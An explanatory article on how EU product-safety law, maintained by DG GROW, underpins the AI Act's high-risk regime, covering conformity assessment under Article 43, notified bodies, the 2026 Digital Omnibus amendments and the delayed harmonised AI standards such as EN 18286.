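# DG GROW, EU product-safety law and conformity assessment under the AI Act

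## What is DG GROW, and why is the AI Act built on its product rules?

DG GROW, the Directorate-General for Internal Market, Industry, Entrepreneurship and SMEs, is a department of the European Commission, the European Union's executive. It looks after the rules under which goods circulate among the 27 member states. People are most likely to know its work from the letters CE on products such as toys and kettles.

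The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Another department, DG CNECT, which handles digital policy, drafted it and leads on it. But for AI systems it treats as high-risk, the Act works much like toy law. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under their own name, must meet a set of requirements, show before sale that the system meets them, sign a declaration and affix the CE marking. The high-risk category covers AI with a safety role in an already regulated product (Annex I) and AI for listed sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, schooling and policing (Annex III).

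Only part of DG GROW's work bears on AI. It maintains the New Legislative Framework (NLF), the 2008 set of common rules and model provisions on which most EU product laws rest. It runs the Commission's side of the European standards system and the public register of notified bodies, the independent organisations that member states designate to assess products. It also manages several laws on products that can now contain AI, including toys, lifts and radio equipment, though the Commission's health department handles medical devices. A DG GROW unit ran the Commission's public consultation on revising the NLF, as LexisNexis' *Commission launches consultation on New Legislative Framework revision* reported.

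### The product rules, step by step

Before 1985 the European Community tended to write technical specifications into law product by product, which was very slow because governments had to agree unanimously on each. In 1985 governments agreed that the law would state the required result and standards bodies would work out the technical means. The NLF tidied up that arrangement in 2008 and gave it a common vocabulary. Cooley's *Proposed revision of EU's New Legislative Framework for CE-marked products* (2025) counts 30 legal acts that follow the NLF's template.

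A plush rabbit with sewn-on eyes, made for two-year-olds, must comply with the EU's 2009 toy safety directive, which a new regulation will replace over the coming years. Among many other things, the directive requires any part that comes off the rabbit to be too big for the child to swallow or inhale. This is an essential requirement, meaning that it sets the result the manufacturer must achieve but doesn't specify how strong the thread has to be.

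The numbers are in EN 71-1, a harmonised standard that the standards body CEN wrote to support the toy law. A tester grips the eye and pulls with a force of 90 newtons, roughly the weight of nine kilograms. If the eye comes off, the tester drops it into a cylinder about 32 millimetres across, which represents a young child's throat, and the eye fails the test if it fits inside.

Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 governs how the Commission requests harmonised standards and what happens to them afterwards. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a product that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity: authorities must assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. Manufacturers don't have to use the standard, but those who choose another method must prove that their product meets the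 requirements.

The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure for showing before sale that the product meets the law. Decision No 768/2008/EC sets out procedures, called modules, from which legislators choose for each kind of product. They range from assessment by the manufacturer alone to modules in which a notified body checks the design and monitors production. The maker of the rabbit may assess it without a notified body if it has followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise a notified body must examine a specimen.

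That decision is one of the two founding acts of the NLF. *European product act*, a briefing by David Ashton of the European Parliament's research service, describes it as a set of reference provisions for use in each sectoral act. Legislators copy from it when they write those acts, so a toymaker has to obey the resulting toy law rather than the decision itself. The other founding act, Regulation (EC) No 765/2008, governs accreditation, which is the public control of the bodies that do the testing, and sets the general principles of the CE marking.

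After the assessment, the manufacturer draws up an EU declaration of conformity, a short document taking legal responsibility for the rabbit, and keeps the technical file for ten years in case an authority asks for it. (The new toy regulation replaces the declaration with a digital product passport, an electronic record attached to the product.) The manufacturer then sews on a label with the CE marking, and the rabbit may be sold anywhere in the EU. The CE marking is the manufacturer's own statement, not an official seal of approval, and no public authority has examined the rabbit.

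Public authorities enter at the last step, market surveillance. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 gives national authorities the power to demand documents, test products from shops and websites, and order a withdrawal or recall. The earlier steps rely heavily on the manufacturer's honesty and competence, so it matters a lot how often authorities check. The figures Ashton gathers are not reassuring. In 2024 authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants, up from 82 the year before. Between April and June 2025 customs and market surveillance authorities checked toys and small electronics on sale on four large online marketplaces. They found that 55% broke the rules, and laboratory tests found 84% dangerous. The authorities had chosen product groups where they expected problems, so the rates are a poor guide to toys in general, but they show that products can reach European buyers without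 meeting the requirements.

The Blue Guide, the Commission's manual on applying EU product rules, is the usual reference for how these acts fit together. The current edition dates from 29 June 2022, according to *Updates on selected EU legislation* (2026), a tracker published by the trade association AREA. The guide explains many points that the laws cover only briefly, such as when a product counts as placed on the market and who qualifies as its manufacturer. Companies and authorities rely on it daily, but only the legislation binds them, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the legislation means.

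### The same steps in the AI Act

Someone who knows toy law can find their way around the high-risk chapter of the AI Act without much help.

| Step in the NLF | Counterpart in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Essential requirements | Articles 8 to 15: risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Harmonised standard and presumption of conformity | Article 40 |
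| Conformity assessment | Article 43, with the provider alone or a notified body |
| EU declaration of conformity | Article 47 |
| CE marking | Article 48, in digital form for digital systems |
| Market surveillance | Article 74, which applies Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 to AI systems |

The AI Act also regulates largely the same parties as EU product law. The provider has the manufacturer's role, and importers and distributors have duties similar to those in toy-safety law. The main addition is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or an employment agency.

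For Annex I systems, the AI Act borrows these steps almost literally, because the AI is inside a product that already goes through them. The Act then applies together with the product's own law, and the two can easily require the same thing twice. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, tries to address this duplication. According to its recitals (the explanatory preamble), the Commission may exempt particular products from particular AI Act requirements where the product law already gives the same protection or better.

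The Omnibus also limits which AI in a regulated product counts as a safety component. The provider must intend it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or performance does not count, even if it is part of a regulated product. If the toy rabbit used a language model to chat with a child, the model would have no safety function in this sense, so the AI Act's high-risk rules would probably not apply to it as a safety component. Toy law would still apply, and under the new toy regulation manufacturers must consider children's mental health.

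In Annex III, the AI Act extends the EU's product rules as well as copying them. A program that ranks job applicants poses no physical danger, and no CE-marking law covered it as such before the Act. The Act still treats it as a product that has a maker, is placed on the market and needs a declaration of conformity.

### Why the Commission chose this model

The AI Act is built on product rules partly because of the limits on the EU's power to legislate. The EU can make laws only where its treaties give it a legal basis, and they give it no general power to make laws on fundamental rights. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonise national laws so that the internal market works, and the Commission must aim for a high level of protection of health, safety and consumers when it proposes such laws. In 2000 the Court of Justice struck down a directive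 on tobacco advertising because Article 114's predecessor gave the EU no general power to regulate markets. A law on this basis has to remove real obstacles to trade or prevent likely ones.

A product law fits that description almost by definition. If France and Poland each wrote their own rules for hiring software, a developer would have to meet two sets of requirements. Under a single EU law, it meets one set and can sell in both countries with one CE marking. The law also protects job applicants, but its legal justification is trade. The AI Act is based mainly on Article 114, with Article 16, on data protection, supporting its rules on police use of biometric identification and similar techniques. The Omnibus names only Article 114 as its legal basis, and the Commission work programme does the same for the planned revision of the NLF.

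None of this required the Commission to choose the NLF, since many Article 114 laws are very different from toy safety law. It could have followed the model of the data protection rules, which give individuals rights and put whoever uses their data under supervision. The Commission's reasons for favouring product safety appear in a report on the safety and liability implications of AI, the Internet of Things and robotics, which it published alongside its White Paper on AI in February 2020. In the report, the Commission started from the existing product laws and examined where they would fail to cover AI.

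It found several gaps. Product law expected a manufacturer to assess the risks before sale, but a system that goes on learning may behave differently a year later. It had no explicit rules about the dangers of faulty training data, or about algorithms so opaque that neither user nor inspector can tell why they produced a result. Whether software sold on its own counted as a product was unclear in many of the laws. The Commission's suggested repairs included a fresh risk assessment after important changes, human oversight from the design stage onwards, and requirements on data and transparency. Much of this list reappears in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. In the Commission's eyes, then, the structure was sound and needed additions for AI. (The liability half of the report fed into a separate reform, the 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software.)

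### The main objection

Critics reply that this structure does not suit AI. It makes sense to do most of the checking on a toy rabbit before sale, because the rabbit is finished when it leaves the factory. If its eyes stay attached during the test, so will the eyes of the next thousand rabbits from the same line. But an AI provider may change its software every week, and the same system may work well with one employer's applicants and badly with another's because the people in the data differ.

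Product-safety rules are harder to apply to rights than to physical hazards. Everyone agrees on what choking is, and inspectors can use a metal cylinder to check whether a toy's eye is small enough to cause it. Discrimination has no comparable test, because whether a hiring tool treats women unlawfully can depend on the job, the employer's reasons and whether a less harmful method was available. Courts weigh these questions case by case. Unlike someone who buys a toy, a rejected applicant did not choose the product, may not know it exists and cannot return it.

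Defenders of the Act answer that it goes further than the product rules for toys. A provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life, design the system to keep logs, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. A substantial modification triggers a new conformity assessment, unless the provider planned the change in advance and the first assessment covered it. Deployers have duties too. Public bodies and some private ones must assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use certain systems, and a person subject to certain decisions may ask for an explanation of the AI's part in them. Defenders can also point out that EU product law had begun to regulate more than the finished object for reasons other than AI. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 extends the CE marking to software and requires manufacturers to handle its security flaws for years after sale.

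This answer addresses the first complaint fairly well, but the second less so. Software that changes is awkward for a system of pre-sale checks, though monitoring and repeat assessments can in principle handle the changes. Logs and human oversight help to uncover discrimination after the fact, but they do not give engineers a limit on acceptable differences between groups. Under the NLF, such limits belong in a technical standard.

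### Who does what

Thierry Breton, Commissioner for the Internal Market from December 2019 to September 2024, oversaw both DG GROW and DG CNECT, and the Commission proposed the AI Act during that time. The Commission that took office in December 2024 gave DG GROW to Stéphane Séjourné, Executive Vice-President for industrial strategy, and DG CNECT to Henna Virkkunen, Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty. Séjourné was still presenting standards policy in October 2026, when EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) quoted him on the Commission's proposal to reform it.

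DG GROW is responsible for the horizontal rules that the AI Act borrows from: the NLF and the standardisation and market surveillance regulations. It also keeps the register of notified bodies. DG CNECT leads on the Act itself. The AI Office, which the Commission set up within DG CNECT in 2024, drafts guidance, coordinates the member states and enforces the Act's separate rules on general-purpose AI models, the large models that underlie chatbots and many other applications. Those rules do not follow the pattern used for toys, and the models do not carry a CE marking.

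Member states do most of the enforcement against high-risk systems. Each must designate at least one market surveillance authority for AI and at least one notifying authority, which appoints and monitors notified bodies. For AI inside a regulated product, the authority that already polices that product normally does the job, so inspectors who test physical products may also have to assess software. By default, financial supervisors oversee banks' AI, and data protection authorities oversee much of the AI that police use. Many governments were late in setting up this system. The European Parliament and Council cite this delay, and the delay in the standards, among their reasons for the Omnibus.

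The main exception to national enforcement is for companies that make both a general-purpose model and an application on top of it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The original Act already gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over such applications. In its November 2025 proposal for the Omnibus, the Commission sought to make the Office the only authority for them, and also for AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, which the Digital Services Act defines as one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. AI in Annex I products would stay with national authorities. The Commission argued that the Office already supervises the model, and that 27 national inquiries into the same chatbot would waste effort and might reach contradictory conclusions. In the negotiations, governments kept national authority over some fields, such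 as law enforcement, border management and finance. The Omnibus enlarged the Office's role broadly along these lines.

This is unusual for product law. No one in Brussels can take over a case from a toy inspector in Lisbon, but the Commission itself now acts as the inspector for a good share of the AI that Europeans use every day.

### The revision of the product rules

While Parliament and Council were fitting AI into the NLF, the Commission was preparing to rewrite the framework. It published an evaluation in November 2022 which, according to Ashton, pointed to two main needs. One was to digitalise the framework, which mainly means changing how product information is shared. The other was to adapt it to the circular economy, because the NLF concentrates on the moment a product first reaches the market, and a repaired or recycled product may need to be assessed again later. This reasoning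 was mainly about physical products, but critics of the AI Act complain of the same weakness, because the framework will also have difficulty with a model that its provider retrains.

In October 2025 Parliament backed a revision of the NLF by 505 votes to 62, with 47 abstentions, in a resolution summarised in the European Parliament's *A new legislative framework for products* (2025). The following month the Commission opened two consultations, one on the NLF and one on the Market Surveillance Regulation, as CMS's *EU product rules overhaul* describes. Both sets of rules were to be combined with the standardisation rules in a "European Product Act", due in the third quarter of 2026. A group of member states, however, told the Council that they expected one act combining the NLF with market surveillance and a separate regulation on standards (Council of the European Union, 2026). The standards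 organisations wanted the same split. CEN and CENELEC's *European Product Act* argues for it because standardisation also covers services and has ties to international standards.

Only the standards part has appeared, in October 2026. The Commission had apparently still not proposed the rest by early December, although a draft law on non-compliant imports was circulating by September. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) reported that the draft would make online marketplaces liable, introduce a market surveillance fee and centralise enforcement. The market surveillance review covers the same themes, so the draft is probably all or part of that project.

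The pressure behind it comes from the growing number of low-value parcels entering the EU. Ashton cites 4.6 billion in 2024, up from 1.4 billion in 2022. France has called for an EU-level market surveillance authority, and the business associations BusinessEurope and Orgalim support one with a carefully limited mandate. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, thinks the problem is enforcement rather than the rules.

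The Commission has not yet published a proposal, so there are no provisions on software to examine, and the preparatory work has mostly dealt with other subjects. According to Ashton, the Commission summarised the replies to its NLF consultation under three themes: the digital product passport, circularity and conformity assessment bodies. Software updates and self-learning systems were not a separate theme.

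The two halves of the revision would affect the AI Act differently. The Act's high-risk procedures were copied from Decision 768/2008, so a new template would not change them until legislators also amended the Act. But the Act applies the Market Surveillance Regulation directly, so new powers for inspectors, or a new European authority above them, could extend to AI systems without an amendment to the Act.

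## How is a high-risk AI system checked before it is sold, and by whom?

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who must check a high-risk system before it is sold. For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider checks the system itself. Outside assessors mainly check biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. None of this is compulsory until the requirements start to apply, on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

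The Omnibus rewrote the part of Article 43 that deals with regulated products. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the old wording next to the new. How much Article 43 requires depends heavily on the product.

### A CV-screening tool

Recruitment software is on the Annex III list, and its provider follows a procedure called internal control (Annex VI). The provider checks that its quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products) meets Article 17 of the Act. It uses the technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the essential requirements. It also checks that how it developed the tool and how it plans to monitor it after sale match the documentation.

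Most of the substance of the check is in the documentation. Under Annex IV, the provider must describe what the tool optimises for, where its training data came from, how accurate it is for particular groups of people and how the provider measured potentially discriminatory effects. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports. Suppose the tool ranks applicants by their resemblance to a company's past hires, few of whom were women over 50. A conscientious provider would notice this while writing the documentation and test its effects. A careless provider could complete the same documentation without learning much, and no outsider has to read it before the tool goes on sale.

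Some recruitment software is exempt from this procedure. Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs into a common format. The provider decides this itself, but must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so software that ranks applicants will almost always be high-risk.

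### A face-identification system

A system that picks people out of a crowd by comparing their faces with a database is a remote biometric identification system. (Unlocking a phone with one's face doesn't count, because the phone only verifies its user's identity.) If the provider has applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission may adopt as a fallback, it can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body under Annex VII. It must use a notified body if neither exists or if it has applied only part of the standard. Every provider of such a system therefore needs a notified body while the standards are missing.

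The provider applies to one notified body and declares that it hasn't sent the same application to another, which makes it harder to seek out a lenient one. The body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and may ask for further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, it must run its own. Where relevant, the body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can get access to the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers set during training), only after trying every other reasonable means, and it must give reasons.

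For facial recognition systems, the training data will often matter most. A system trained mainly on light-skinned faces may misidentify other people more often, and the notified body can check the data for this imbalance and test the system for its effects. If the body refuses a certificate because of the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, and the body carries out periodic audits during that time.

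If the police or the immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority assesses it instead of a notified body. In many countries this will be the data protection authority, which has probably never certified a product. If the AI Office supervises a biometric system because its maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, the Office is also responsible for the outside assessment, but the European Parliament and Council require it to entrust the work to notified bodies acting on the Commission's behalf.

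### AI in a medical device

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Section A laws, which cover toys, lifts, radio equipment, medical devices and several other products, apply together with the Act. The Act's requirements don't apply directly to products under the Section B laws, and equivalent rules have to be added to those laws instead. Motor vehicles are in Section B, so the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts future technical rules under vehicle law.

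Software that marks possible tumours on scans falls under the Medical Devices Regulation, which is listed in Section A. Its manufacturer follows that regulation's procedure, which for diagnostic software nearly always involves a notified body. The body examines the clinical evidence and the manufacturer's quality system, as it would for any such device, and checks the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment. For instance, it would ask whether the training scans resemble those of the patients the software is meant for, and whether a radiologist can understand and overrule a result.

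One weakness of borrowing procedures in this way is that several product laws let a manufacturer choose a procedure without any audit of its quality management system. Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues at Germany's national accreditation body found this when they compared the borrowed procedures with Annex VII in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026). They regard a one-off inspection as inconclusive for an AI system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque, because a lot depends on how the company reacts when the system's behaviour changes.

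The original Article 43(3) added checks of the technical documentation to the product procedure, but no such audit. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have added the audit and dropped the technical checks. Parliament and Council ended up requiring both, which Jacobs and colleagues had argued for.

Another gap they found is still open. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product's own law requires third-party assessment, and the Medical Devices Regulation exempts most custom-made devices from that assessment, including some in its highest risk class. None of the AI Act's high-risk requirements therefore apply to the AI in such a device, however much harm it could do.

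In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B as part of a separate reform of medical device law. The Omnibus kept them in Section A, so the AI Act and medical device law will both apply to them unless the reform moves them. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reported that speakers at a conference in Barcelona wanted a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products.

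### An AI safety component in a machine

The Omnibus changed which law mainly governs AI in machinery. A factory robot may use a camera and a trained model to stop its arm when someone comes near. Before the Omnibus, both the AI Act and machinery law would have governed that model. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that the Machinery Regulation becomes the main law for AI with a safety function in a machine. The regulation replaces the older machinery directive on 20 January 2027.

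The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's essential requirements and its rules on quality management, log-keeping, post-market monitoring and serious incidents. This duty is firmer than the one for vehicles, which has no deadline and only requires the Commission to take the AI Act into account. Until there are AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act.

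The regulation already has some rules for machine learning. A notified body must assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, even if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards. The regulation also requires control systems of this kind to keep the machine within its defined task and space. The wording most naturally fits a component that keeps learning in the factory. It is less clear how far it applies to a model that the manufacturer trained once and then froze, as the robot's probably would be.

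Industry argued that without the transfer, products would be assessed twice. A robot maker, for example, would have had to satisfy two laws, each with its own vocabulary and standards, for one component. The argument has some merit, but the original AI Act already made its requirements part of the product's existing assessment, and the Omnibus's own recitals describe those requirements as complementing product law without duplicating it. The transfer probably does more to reduce paperwork and legal uncertainty than to avoid second examinations.

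Others worry that protection will weaken as the rules move from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP notes that the outcome depends on what the Commission writes. If the Commission is late, machines will have only the Machinery Regulation's existing rules. The list of provisions to carry over also omits the AI Act's duties for deployers, including an employer's duty to tell workers before using a high-risk system at their workplace. The Commission's new power covers the regulation's safety requirements but not its assessment procedures. The amended Article 43(3), which combines an audit with technical checks, no longer applies to machinery, so the gap that Jacobs and colleagues described may remain there, although there is no obvious reason to examine a robot's vision system less completely than a scanner's.

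### Which AI in a product is high-risk?

Under Article 6(1), AI in any of these products is high-risk if it is a safety component or itself the product, and if the product requires third-party assessment under the law that covers it. The Omnibus excludes AI that serves only convenience or performance from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that speeds up a robot arm to raise output serves performance, but it is still a safety component if a fault could swing the arm into a worker. Under the Omnibus, third-party assessment also doesn't count if the product needs it solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

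It was unclear how the condition about third-party assessment applied to product laws that let a manufacturer avoid the notified body by following harmonised standards, as a toy maker can. Read strictly, such a law doesn't require third-party assessment, so AI in the product would never be high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues argued that the AI is high-risk whether or not the manufacturer uses the standards. The amended Article 43(3) supports their reading, since it expressly lets manufacturers of high-risk products rely on standards.

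High-risk status doesn't by itself require a third-party check, according to recital 20 of the Omnibus. A manufacturer may still assess its own product where the product law allows it, but only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's essential requirements. If it hasn't, it needs a notified body. It is unclear who would audit the quality management system of a manufacturer that qualifies for self-assessment, because the procedure Article 43(3) refers to gives that task to a notified body.

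### How a notified body gets its powers

A testing company usually starts with accreditation. Each member state has one national accreditation body, a public authority that checks whether the company is competent and impartial. The association of these bodies recommends the standard EN ISO/IEC 17065 for companies that want to carry out Annex VII assessments, because it is meant for certifying products and Annex VII involves more than auditing a management system.

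The company then applies to a notifying authority in its own country. The company must be independent of the providers it assesses and of their competitors, must not sell them consultancy, and must have permanent staff who know the relevant types of AI and data. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object, or two months if the company has no accreditation certificate. Germany planned to reuse its existing authorities. *Notification*, by the network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the regulator already notifies bodies for radio equipment and will also notify bodies for the AI in that equipment.

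A notification covers only certain kinds of AI, and the Omnibus introduced codes to describe them. AIP codes refer to the product law, AIB codes to the type of biometric system and AIH codes to the technology. A body that wants to assess tumour-detection software would apply for AIP 0111 (medical devices) and AIH 0204 (machine learning on images and video). To assess face identification, it would apply for AIB 0201 and AIH 0204. Another code covers emerging technologies, including agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

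The Omnibus also tries to speed up designation. A body can submit a single application under the AI Act and a product law, with a joint assessment, if the product law provides for this. A body designated under several Section A laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act.

Bodies already designated under a Section A law may meanwhile assess AI in those products without an AI Act designation, if their existing notification covered independence and AI competence. According to the recitals, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in January 2028, six months before the requirements for these products apply. Article 43(3) only requires the bodies to apply for designation by 28 January 2028, so a body that has applied in time but is still waiting for a decision may not know whether it can continue.

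*Article 35* (European Commission) requires the Commission to publish a list of the bodies notified under the Act and keep it up to date. There appears to be no reliable count of designations so far, but other evidence suggests a slow start. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of national preparations, found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their AI authorities. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported a warning from Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, that too few organisations would be able to review AI devices. *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a paper on AI in medical devices, also expected shortages and recommended letting existing bodies assess AI under their current designations. Existing bodies stand to benefit from an easier route, but they have also been through a similar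 round of designations for the medical device rules.

### Should more systems have an outside check?

Self-assessment is cheaper and quicker than outside assessment, and it doesn't depend on outside assessors, who may be in short supply. The provider also knows its system better than an outsider would. The present division between self-assessment and outside assessment is partly due to limited capacity. The original Act's recitals limited outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had little experience with this kind of risk. The shortage could get worse, since the Cyber Resilience Act also requires assessors with related skills. *CHAPTER IV*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's text of that act, gives 11 December 2026 as the date by which member states should strive to have enough assessors.

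A notified body is more independent than the provider's own staff, but the provider chooses it and pays its fees. In the best-known failure, the French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that the rules then in force gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced inspections or test the devices, though they had to act on signs that something was wrong. Annex VII of the AI Act goes further by requiring the body to do its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory, but this still depends on the body noticing that they are.

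The Act's allocation of outside checks is hard to justify by risk alone. Self-assessment works tolerably for many physical products partly because customers notice when they break. A rejected applicant can't tell that a CV tool undervalues women who took a career break, and the employer may be content with it. An outside examiner would be useful here, at least to check whether the provider ran the obvious tests. The Commission can extend Annex VII to the other Annex III systems without new legislation, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Because the capacity of notified bodies is uncertain, extending it now would mostly create a queue, but hiring and credit scoring seem good candidates for later.

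### After the sale

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to the CV tool as it adapts to new data don't count if the provider described in advance how it would adapt and how it would stay within the requirements. Using the tool to select staff for dismissal would be a new purpose and need a new assessment. Where a notified body issued the certificate, that body decides whether a change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider decides and has an obvious incentive to call every update minor.

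An employer that substantially modifies a high-risk tool becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties. Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers units of an unchanged model that are sold later. However, if a public authority is going to use the system, the provider and the authority must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

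Providers must also monitor how their systems perform in use, under a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Omnibus made the template for this plan voluntary, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish it with guidance. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, but within 10 days if someone has died and within two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination by a CV tool, although a provider can report discrimination only after someone has detected it.

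Several other laws cover risks or harm that the AI Act's procedures do not. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its Cyber Resilience Act declaration of conformity covers them. The General Product Safety Regulation is a safety net for consumer products, including those with AI that isn't high-risk. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, that causes injury, property damage or loss of data, even if they were not at fault. Jacobs and colleagues point out that a CE marking is no defence. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. But the directive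 doesn't compensate someone merely for losing a job opportunity. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in such cases, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025, so a rejected applicant has to rely on discrimination law, data protection law and national rules on fault.

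## Why are the AI standards late, and what can providers use without them?

Providers of high-risk AI systems have only one harmonised standard so far, and it covers their quality management. Drafts on the other subjects the Commission asked for, such as risk management and data, are still unfinished more than a year after the last deadline. The main cause was probably the timetable, which allowed less than two years for work that commonly takes about three, on subjects where the drafters had little earlier work to draw on. Providers can show compliance by other means, but they then have to justify their methods themselves.

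### From request to Official Journal

Under Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the Commission starts the process with a formal request. For AI, DG CNECT leads on the content. Before adopting a request, the Commission consults the standards bodies and other interested organisations. It must also ask for the opinion of a committee of member states, which DG GROW chairs. The standards bodies then have a month to accept or refuse.

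CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC accepted the AI request and gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. Its working groups write the drafts. European Commission officials attend as observers but do not vote or draft. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission counted seven observers, all from DG CNECT, including five from one unit of the AI Office. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from DG CNECT and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, reviewed every draft.

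A finished draft goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies collect comments from anyone interested and send them to JTC 21, which revises the text. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote, after which CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

At this point the standard has no legal effect under the AI Act. The Commission first checks that it meets the terms of the request and gives the protection the Act requires. For AI, the Commission decided to do this with its own staff, in two AI Office units supported by the JRC. If those units are satisfied, the Commission adopts a decision publishing the standard's reference in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. DG GROW manages the procedure and keeps the public record of these decisions. Parliament or a member state can still object after the reference appears, and the Commission must then decide whether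 to keep, restrict or withdraw it.

### The ten subjects

The Commission sent its first request for AI standards (M/593, or C(2023)3215) in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. It covered ten subjects and set a deadline of April 2025. The table matches these subjects with the main European drafts, which have the prefix "prEN". The drafts are listed in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July list from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

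| Subject requested | Article of the Act | Main European standard or draft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284, and prEN 18283 on bias |
| Record-keeping through logs | 12 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18281, for computer vision only |
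| Robustness | 15 | None in the July list |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | 17 | EN 18286 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 |

In October 2026, JTC 21's catalogue still listed all the requested standards except EN 18286 as under development, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updates.

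The Commission replaced the request in June 2025 with M/613, or C(2025)3871. The *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) kept the same ten subjects, brought the details into line with the final text of the Act, moved the deadline to 31 August 2025 and asked for progress reports every three months. CEN and CENELEC must also take account, where appropriate, of work by ETSI, the third European standards body, notably on cybersecurity.

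The Commission set the new August deadline only ten weeks in advance. *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC had already said in April that the work would probably finish in 2026. The two bodies missed the August deadline too.

### What the first standard covers

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it was on sale by 24 July, as shown by a notice from BSI, the British standards body (*EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management*, 2026). The reference in the Official Journal came three months later. Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 gave the standard its legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es reports that the Commission announced this on 19 October (*La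 Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026).

The two publications are easy to confuse. A provider who followed EN 18286 in the summer had no presumption of conformity, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* already called the standard harmonised in July.

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which covers the provider's quality management system. According to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the draft turned that article's duties into controls that a company can implement and an auditor can check. The contents page of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* begins with identifying the applicable legal requirements and setting a compliance strategy, followed by management's responsibilities.

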